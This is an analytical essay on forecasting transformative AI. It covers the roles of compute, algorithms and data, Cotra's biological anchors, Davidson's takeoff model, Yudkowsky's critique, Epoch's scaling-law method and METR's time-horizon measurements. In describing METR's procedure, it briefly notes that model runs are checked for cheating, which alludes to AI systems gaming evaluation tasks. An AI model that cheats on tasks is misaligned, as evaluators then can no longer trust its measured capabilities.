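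Lanier's objection applies best to programs that people write line by line. The code that trains a neural network can be fairly short, because the network's abilities come from millions or billions of connection strengths. Training adjusts these automatically, so nobody has to write them or keep track of them. Trained networks still fail in unexpected ways, so Lanier's complaint about reliability has held up better than his doubts about progress.

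### Compute, algorithms and data

Commenting on Moravec's paper, Sandberg asked, "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec did not give a number in his reply, but researchers can now estimate one for large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes progress in such systems to computing power (or compute), algorithms and data.

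The largest recent comparison is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects, to its developer, its release date and its training compute, the total number of operations used to produce the model. It attributed most of the top models' performance to compute, with 77% for the best early model and 88% for the best late one.

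Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between these two models, while improvements shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of only 7.5. If these figures are right, Moravec was largely correct that hardware drives progress in the most capable models.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the importance of compute. It starts with Meta's Llama 70B, although OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, during the same early period. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold per year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of 14, not 5,000, over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the early and late periods. With 14-fold growth in compute and a 7.5-fold gain from shared improvements, compute accounts for a little over half of the combined gain,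 measured in orders of magnitude.

The factor of 7.5 itself seems reasonable. It means the compute needed for a given score halved about every seven months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates, which imply halving times of six to eight months, though it later questions them.

Better methods matter more for small models. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. McCarthy could take this as evidence that programming skill replaces hardware. But one of the techniques behind such differences is training a small model on a larger model's answers, which requires somebody to have first used the compute to train the larger model.

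Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, questioned whether algorithms and compute are separate causes of AI progress. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern network and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested made the network only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design. Even with estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

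Most of the remaining gain came from methods that help more as computers get faster. One such method is the transformer, introduced in 2017, which processes all the words of a passage together during training. It succeeded the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads text one piece at a time. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gives a ratio of 77.

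Extrapolating to 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. They attributed 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude, to just two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from. They had to extrapolate far, because their largest network had only 29 million adjustable connection strengths. The gain they found also explains only part of the 22,000-fold estimate.

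If the result holds, progress in algorithms depends on progress in hardware. A researcher who tried a transformer on a slow computer would have gained little and might well have abandoned the idea. Hall suspected the same of early AI. The result also bears on a disagreement in the 1998 email discussion. Hanson thought that progress in AI came from many small insights that take years to accumulate, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a few large ones. For language models, two large changes seem to have produced most of the gains, but only for people with enough computing power.

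Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues this from experience and acknowledges that it presents no detailed evidence. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment of the kind missing from Moravec's history. The experimenters took typical published recipes for building and training a network, and typical public collections of text, from the years 2019 to 2025. They trained networks by pairing recipes and texts from different years, and found that most of the improvement came from the text.

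The experiment was fairly small, which would matter if newer recipes helped more at larger scale. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most changes to transformers since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size they tested. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most software progress has come from better data, and warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

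The importance of data supports Hanson's second objection. Researchers who worked on language were right that programs lacked knowledge, but they expected people to enter it by hand, as in Cyc, which McCarthy described as a "large but spotty collection" of common-sense facts. Language models acquire knowledge by processing enormous amounts of text, which takes computing power. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the text grows 2.5-fold per year and compute fivefold. If so, more than half of the growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude, goes into processing more text.

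McCarthy was therefore right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough. A billion PDP-10s would execute 10^15 instructions per second, and a single AI chip now performs about that many operations on 16-bit numbers, but the systems that run on such chips depend on learning methods that he and Moravec did not have. His other claim, that the computers of 1976 were already fast enough, has gained no support. At small scale, all the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could identify increase a computer's effectiveness less than a hundredfold. A program that does much better might exist, but fifty years of research have not produced one.

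Moravec was right that researchers needed far more computing power, and that learning would replace much of the programming. He also expected factories to process large sets of training examples on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, then copy the finished program into every robot. The brain figure applies to the robot's computer, but the date at which anyone can create the program depends on the factory's larger one.

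## From running a brain to training one

Later forecasters tried to estimate how many operations it takes to train a capable model, rather than how fast a computer must run to match a brain. Their estimates are totals in FLOP instead of rates in FLOP/s, so a slow computer can reach the same total by running longer, and many computers can share the work.

The simplest way to get such an amount from a brain figure is to treat growing up as training. By the age of 32, a person has lived for about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough, the brain has by then performed

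10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

A one-teraflop brain gives 10^21 FLOP.

AI developers passed both estimates of a brain's lifetime computation years ago. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP, or a hundred lifetimes of a one-teraflop brain. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, or two and a half lifetimes at the higher estimate of 10^24 FLOP. Neither model could do most of what an adult can do. Computing 10^24 FLOP now costs about $1.4 million on H100 chips that rent for $2 per hour and run at 40% of their peak 10^15 operations per second.

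If either brain figure is right, a lifetime's worth of computation is clearly not enough with the training methods of those years. Those methods may use computation less efficiently than a child's brain does. The 10^24 FLOP also exclude the evolution that shaped the newborn's brain.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around this problem in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She wrote that most of her effort so far had gone into the high-level structure. She wanted to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined it as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster.

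To make the forecast, Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods and in which year a project could afford that much. She focused on compute because it is easy to measure and because many old ideas in machine learning had worked only once researchers could run them on faster computers.

For the first question, Cotra used biological anchors, quantities taken from biology that might resemble the compute needed for training. The lifetime anchor scales up the calculation above. Epoch AI gives the anchor's starting value as 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the simple product. The extra factor probably reflects Cotra's view that human designs are usually much less efficient than nature's. She also noted that a low value would have implied that any project as large as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of producing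 transformative AI, and AlphaStar clearly wasn't transformative. Her median for this anchor was 10^28 FLOP.

The evolution anchor counts all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her median estimate was 10^41 FLOP, or about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal over a billion years (3 × 10^16 seconds). Using this anchor means treating evolution as a search for a good brain and assuming that engineers would need as much computation for their own search.

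The three neural network anchors carried most of the weight. Here Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about as many FLOP per "subjective second" as a brain performs per second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second, which for reading is three or four words. A model that runs at 1,000 times the brain's speed but also reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second therefore counts as equal to the brain. The calculation then has four steps:

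1. Take the brain's FLOP per subjective second.
2. Find how many parameters (adjustable connection strengths) a neural network with that much processing typically has.
3. Estimate from experiments with smaller networks how many training examples so many parameters need.
4. Multiply the number of examples by the length of each example in subjective seconds, and by the FLOP per subjective second.

The length in the last step is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The horizon may be as short as one sentence when the task is to judge whether a sentence is true, but when the task is to run a company, it might take months to tell whether a change helped. Cotra could not measure which horizon a transformative model would need, so she divided the range from one second to 10^9 seconds among the three anchors.

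Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose objections come below, quoted Cotra's central inputs as 10^16 operations per second, 3 × 10^14 parameters and 10^13 training updates. These give 10^29 FLOP with a horizon of one second and 10^38 with a horizon of 10^9 seconds, a difference of nine orders of magnitude. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor uses the same steps but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, far fewer than a brain-sized network would have. It assumes a long horizon, because a mutation's effect on fitness became clear only after an animal had lived and bred.

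| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
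| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The weights are her own judgement and aren't determined by biology. The researcher David Roodman reviewed an early draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of spreading weight across several anchors. The anchors contradict one another, so at most one can be right, and an average over them describes Cotra's uncertainty rather than brains.

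### From compute to a date

Cotra made three assumptions to estimate when a project could afford these amounts of compute. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a share she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

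If algorithms also improve twofold every 2.5 years, "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows each year by a factor of 1.32 from algorithms, 1.32 from prices and 1.41 from spending, or about 2.5 combined.

A rough calculation reproduces Cotra's date. The middle of her distribution falls within the medium-horizon anchor, whose median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 3 × 10^11 times the training compute of GPT-3. At 2.5-fold growth per year from 2020, reaching that level takes 29 years, until 2049. The full calculation, which included the faster start and the later limits, gave a median of 2052, with a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

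She did not present the output as a complete forecast. She thought it was too high for the near future, because datasets, testing or regulation might hold back a project that could pay for the compute, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found a different route by then.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her dates for transformative AI earlier, giving it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported the change in her median. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and found progress surprisingly fast. She still saw reasons for later dates in possible regulation, the huge investments required and the difficulty of turning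 capable AI into economic change. None of these reasons involves a new estimate of the brain's computing power.

### How much depends on the brain figure

A thousandfold error in the brain figure affects the anchors differently. The lifetime anchor multiplies the figure by a fixed number of seconds and the genome anchor by a fixed amount of data, so both change a thousandfold. The evolution anchor starts from a worm, so it changes only if the error also applies to worms, for instance because each synaptic event takes more operations than Cotra assumed.

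The neural network anchors use the brain figure twice, to set how much the model computes in each subjective second and how many parameters it has. The number of parameters then determines how much data the model needs. If data must grow in proportion to parameters, training compute grows with the square of the brain figure, so a thousandfold error in the figure becomes a millionfold error in training compute. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that data and parameters should grow roughly in proportion. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* counted that paper as evidence against the dates from the neural network anchors.

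The table converts these errors into years. The third row uses a later estimate of actual growth.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Thousandfold error | Millionfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's assumptions) | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.7-fold (the same, once spending has reached its limit) | 12 years | 25 years |
| 12-fold | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |

Moravec expected computer speed to double every 18 months, so a thousandfold error in his brain estimate would shift his forecast by 15 years. Cotra's forecast is less sensitive to such an error in the anchors that use the brain figure once and about as sensitive in those that use it twice. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, which can grow to eight in the neural network anchors, almost as much uncertainty as the horizon contributes.

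Cotra inherited Moravec's brain figure and his practice of extrapolating prices. She added the cost of training, progress in algorithms and explicit probabilities. Moravec thought supercomputers were too expensive for AI, but Cotra allowed a training run to cost 1% of a large economy's output. Her larger budget makes sense because a developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows.

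### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra treated the arrival of transformative AI as a single event and left out the help that earlier AI systems would give in developing it. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), included both the lead-up and this help in a 2023 report. He took the compute needed for full automation mostly from Cotra's anchors, so his forecast also depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He then asked how far AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, is from AI that can do all of them.

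Davidson's best guess was that the second kind needs 10,000 times as much effective compute. He based this on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. At Cotra's growth rate of 2.5-fold per year, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. The median in Davidson's simulation is only three years, because partly capable AI attracts more investment and takes over some of the research on chips and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

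The feedback also brings the date forward. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives about 2040 for full automation in the original model. That model required 10^36 effective FLOP for full automation, a figure between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

Davidson's forecast is easier to test than earlier ones because it treats automation as gradual. It relates compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, so observers can compare it with existing systems years before full automation. Moravec's argument gives only one number to check, and only once the hardware arrives.

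### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that all of this repeated an old mistake. In 2021 he wrote an imaginary dialogue in which he debates Moravec, then later forecasters, and finally Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can plot the first but know almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either one is enough to ruin the forecast.

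Yudkowsky compared the brain's computation with its energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He wrote that they also use computation in different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people don't know how a brain uses its operations or how a future AI would.

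Yudkowsky cited Moravec as a precedent, mistakenly reading *Mind Children* as a forecast of strong AI for about 2010. His more interesting point is that Moravec, from a modern point of view, overlooked the computation needed for training. But in 1988 people wrote a chess program and then ran it, and neural networks had only a few layers because deeper ones didn't learn. Hardly anyone could have known that AI developers would one day use far more computation to train a model than to run it once. Cotra corrected the omission by assuming the methods of 2020, and Yudkowsky expected a later method to make the quantity she estimated as irrelevant as Moravec's.

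He also thought that such estimates predictably err on the high side. Like Moravec, he stressed how much faster processors are than neurons. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel parts, but slow parts can't in general carry out a long chain of steps as quickly. The computation needed to build a mind should also fall as knowledge accumulates. He thought researchers who knew nothing would need as much computation as evolution used, and that as they learned more, the requirement would fall towards what it takes to run one brain, or below it.

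In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy has a good reply to this. If the brute-force route would work, the computation it needs is an upper limit, and Cotra's estimate is informative. If it wouldn't work, nobody can say that her dates are too late. Yudkowsky granted that this was partly fair and separated his two claims: the biological estimate tells us very little about the date, and he expected AI before 2050 for other reasons.

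Yudkowsky argued that if algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years, they improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher with 2006 methods and fifty times the compute should have been able to reproduce anything deep learning had achieved by 2021. Similarly, a pre-transformer network should have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. He found both implications absurd. The LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on the second, since they measured a gap much larger than twofold.

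He added that forecasters tend to put AI thirty years ahead, a habit the writer Charles Platt had noticed in the 1980s. Cotra's 2020 report, for example, gave 2050. His character says of such estimates, "It's never worked. It's never going to work," in a passage reproduced in *Bio Anchors*.

### Karnofsky and Alexander

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had explained Cotra's method to general readers (Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*), and he soon answered Yudkowsky's criticism. He thought most of it was misdirected because the anchors are meant to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. If an expensive way of building transformative AI becomes affordable in some year, somebody will probably build it that way or find a cheaper way first. New methods make the date earlier, as one would expect if the original date is an upper limit. Cotra had discussed such alternative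 paths in her report, and she had treated her median as a central estimate only after allowing for obstacles that would delay the date.

The argument holds only if the expensive route works. Yudkowsky suspected that a design like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would probably succeed with decades of innovation in training. This was their main disagreement, and a better estimate of the brain's computing power would not have settled it.

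Karnofsky replied to the comparison with watts that he would take a forecast based on energy use seriously if AI improved steadily with the power it used and had reached the abilities of insects at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computation did have roughly these properties. He also saw no reason why engineers should use computation less intelligently than evolution did, which makes the evolution anchor a reasonable, though extremely high, upper limit.

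Karnofsky defended Moravec too. He thought that even if *Mind Children* had forecast AI for 2010 to 2020, the forecast would look impressive for 1988, provided that AI arrived between 2025 and 2060. The usual alternative in 1988 was to ignore the possibility. This defence depends on an outcome that nobody knew in 2021, but it is stronger with the book's actual dates for AI, which were later.

A plot of past forecasts fits the thirty-year habit only loosely. Excluding predictions for dates after 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, and he knew people who had used the same report to arrive at dates within 15 years. Cotra had also tried to show that her method would have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years. If she was right, the thirty-year gap was a coincidence of when she wrote.

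Scott Alexander covered the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, whose subtitle calls the method "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". By 2026 he had more evidence, and he wrote on the blog that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared and that more compute had kept producing better models in a mostly predictable way. The main exception was a jump around 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering. He thought this jump was too small to undermine Cotra's approach.

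Yudkowsky did better on the date. He had reasoned that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better. Alexander thinks the first is happening, so he sides with Cotra on the method and with Yudkowsky on the direction of her error. Yudkowsky's suspicion about the limits of GPT-3's design also looks doubtful, since models have improved far beyond GPT-3, although developers have added much to the original design.

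### How the assumptions have fared

Crox compared Davidson's inputs, many of which resemble Cotra's, with Epoch AI's measurements up to 2025. The table sets these beside Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025.

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Crox, from Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold |
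| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |

The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra on spending, because she expected a rapid rise before 2025. Alexander, who gives a total of 10.7-fold instead of 12-fold, considers her close on both spending and prices. He puts her expected total at 3.6-fold, but this may be a mistake, because her assumptions multiply to about 2.5. He also gives 3.6-fold as the actual growth in physical compute, so he may have repeated that number by accident.

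The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other part. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019. By 2019, matching the best network of 2012 took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark they can optimise directly than on a broad task that combines vision, language and movement.

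Halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold per year, so her adjustment to 1.3-fold accounts for only about a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the rest came from her source. Alexander explains that the pace depends on the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 network was easy by 2019, and researchers find bigger savings at the frontier, where much is left to improve.

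In the rough calculation, the faster growth rate cuts the time needed to get from GPT-3's training compute to the medium-horizon anchor from 29 years to 11. This moves the date from 2049 to 2031 without changing the brain figure or the anchors. At Cotra's growth rate, the anchor's compute would have to be about ten million times too high to produce an equally large shift on its own.

Some contemporaries had noticed the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly repeated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned in passing how little research supported its estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected to her use of single fixed values for algorithmic progress and falling prices. Her probabilities covered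 13 orders of magnitude in the anchors but allowed hardly any uncertainty in the growth rates, so they were less cautious than they looked.

The threefold rate is uncertain because the effect of better algorithms is hard to separate from the effects of more compute and better data. The retrospectives also don't show that 2030 is right, because they compare Cotra's median with the dates that AI researchers and forecasters now expect, and those dates could also be wrong.

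Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold per year for long. In the discussion of his article, *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. From there, spending would reach Cotra's limit of one per cent of the American economy, about $300 billion, around 2032. At her own growth rate, starting from the same sum, it would have taken until about 2044. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, effective compute will probably grow more slowly from then on.

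Training has already passed the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. Crox put the best systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP. At 12-fold annual growth, developers would have passed the anchor's median of 10^28 around the end of 2025. Nothing like a second Industrial Revolution has followed so far, but Cotra gave this anchor only 5% weight, and economic effects may lag behind training by years.

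The one-teraflop estimate does badly in the same test. It would lower the medium-horizon anchor by up to a factor of a million, to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, an amount that training runs should have reached in 2026. This is evidence against combining a one-teraflop brain with a medium horizon and training as efficient as Cotra assumed. A defender of the estimate can still keep it by giving up either of the other two assumptions.

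Alexander also tries to test the horizons, but less convincingly. He argues that the anchor based on seconds is ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But he is using the time a person needs for a task, as the research organisation METR measures it, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of data needed to judge a change during training. A model that can do an hour's work after learning mainly by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon, is evidence that training with short horizons can be enough for long tasks. Cotra drew that conclusion herself in 2022.

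Crox's second change to Davidson's model lowered the compute requirement for full automation. *Takeoff speeds update* cites surveys of AI researchers and METR's tests of research engineering as signs that existing systems could automate 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research. Crox chose 2.5% for the systems of late 2024. With that figure, Davidson's relation between compute and automation gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, 5,000 times less than the original 10^36.

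The faster growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox's average over several scenarios, with some slowdown in growth, was 2030. The new requirement is within a factor of two of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, but this is weak support for the anchor because the 2.5% is a rough judgement, and at 1% Crox's requirement would be more than twice as high.

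Crox based the new requirement on what existing AI systems could do and how much compute had gone into them, rather than on the brain's operations per second. Only Davidson still drew on biology, using animal brains to estimate how much more compute AI systems would need.

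## Compute-based forecasts without a brain figure

A forecaster who works from the performance of existing AI systems, as Crox did, doesn't need to know how many computer operations match the work of one neuron. Epoch AI tried this approach in 2023, using the errors that language models make when they predict text. Most later forecasts use the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

### The direct approach

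A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more training compute, a regularity known as a scaling law. The Chinchilla paper described it as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The excess, L − E, measures how far the model's predictions still are from actual human text.

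Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gave this excess a practical meaning. (An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time.) They imagined a judge who reads a text token by token and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token shifts the odds, and for an ideal judge the logarithm of the odds moves by about L − E per token. A human judge misses most of the evidence and needs s times as many tokens, where s is the "slowdown". A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, which takes about

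k = s × ln 9 / (L − E) tokens.

The method's central assumption is that if a model can fool an expert for k tokens, it is at least as competent as the people it imitates at work of that length. For example, if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from human ones, the method assumes the model can do the work of writing papers.

Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and the best split of that compute between parameters and text give an excess of 0.24. An ideal judge would need about nine tokens to recognise Chinchilla's writing. Epoch's staff guessed that the slowdown s is between about 10 and 289, and that transformative AI requires a k between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 53 and 21,000. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 490 tokens, roughly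 a page, to recognise Chinchilla's writing.

To last 21,000 tokens, a model needs an excess of 0.0056, which is 43 times smaller. The excess is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.154, so this takes about 4 × 10^10 times as much compute, or 3 × 10^34 FLOP in total. A fuller formula, which allows for judges who settle on the wrong answer, gives about four times that total. The simpler formula's result happens to equal the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

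Because the exponent is small, doubling k takes about 90 times as much compute, and so does halving the slowdown. The staff's range for the slowdown corresponds to almost ten orders of magnitude of compute, and the range for k to almost eleven. If the two errors are independent, the combined range is about 14 orders of magnitude.

Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's model for spreading its estimates over more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own method is hardly more precise. Its advantage is that experiments could narrow the range. To measure the slowdown, they proposed having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. They also suggested predicting the compute needed to master noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then comparing the predictions with what developers had used. They had done neither when they published.

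Epoch AI's interactive version turns the compute requirement into a date by adding forecasts of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, much as Cotra did. The largest training runs had reached about 10^25 FLOP by early 2023. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the rate Crox reported, it would reach 3 × 10^34 FLOP around the end of 2031.

A machine can be competent without seeming human. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves that no human would make. Barnett and Besiroglu accept this objection, so they call their estimate an upper bound. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post that explains the method, adds that its author isn't predicting that developers will train transformative models to copy people exactly. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) suggests stating this more prominently,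 since the result is a forecast of an upper bound and holds only if the scaling law and the other assumptions do.

The upper bound is open to doubt. A judge with a slowdown of 53 ignores about 98% of the evidence. If the ignored part includes a mistake in a proof, the paper passes even though the proof is wrong. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for a judge with special tools and unlimited time, but such a judge has a smaller slowdown, and each halving of the slowdown raises the compute requirement another ninetyfold.

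The extrapolation is also very long. At the target, the excess is only a third of one per cent of E, so a small error in the fitted law could change the answer enormously. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the law comes from one kind of model and one dataset, and that they don't know whether its form holds that far.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on tasks instead of text. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such tasks in much less than two hours.

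METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, though METR relies on estimates for some tasks. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

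probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h/4^(1/b).

GPT-5, from August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it doesn't have an even chance at every task of that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

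To estimate h, METR needs tasks that are long enough for the model to fail often. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated h for 14 of its 33 models. By May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the tasks in this set were also too short, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR released another set of results on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is a little over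 four doublings from GPT-5's horizon.

### Which horizon is enough

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses these horizons to estimate how much effective compute human-level AI requires. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group credits the older brain-based forecasts with a surprisingly good record but thinks test performance is now better evidence.

Their first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the forecast uses the same date formula as Moravec's, with horizons instead of computing speeds. The required horizon replaces the brain figure, and the forecasters have to guess it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his guess for the required horizon at 80% reliability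 from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In the simple formula, Kokotajlo's lower threshold requires 1.6 fewer doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months. The shorter doubling time matters more if many doublings remain. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, so a model with an 80% horizon of one hour would need 11 doublings to reach that length. Shortening each doubling by 1.5 months brings the date forward by 16 months.

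If the horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold error in the required horizon changes the forecast date by only 13 months, compared with five years for a tenfold error in Moravec's brain figure. But forecasters can't rule out a much larger error in the required horizon.

The full model has 33 parameters and allows for slower growth in compute and for AI systems that speed up AI research. It also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. The AI Futures Project argues that this must happen eventually, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. METR found no such acceleration in its older data, on models released between 2019 and March 2025, which steady exponential growth fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

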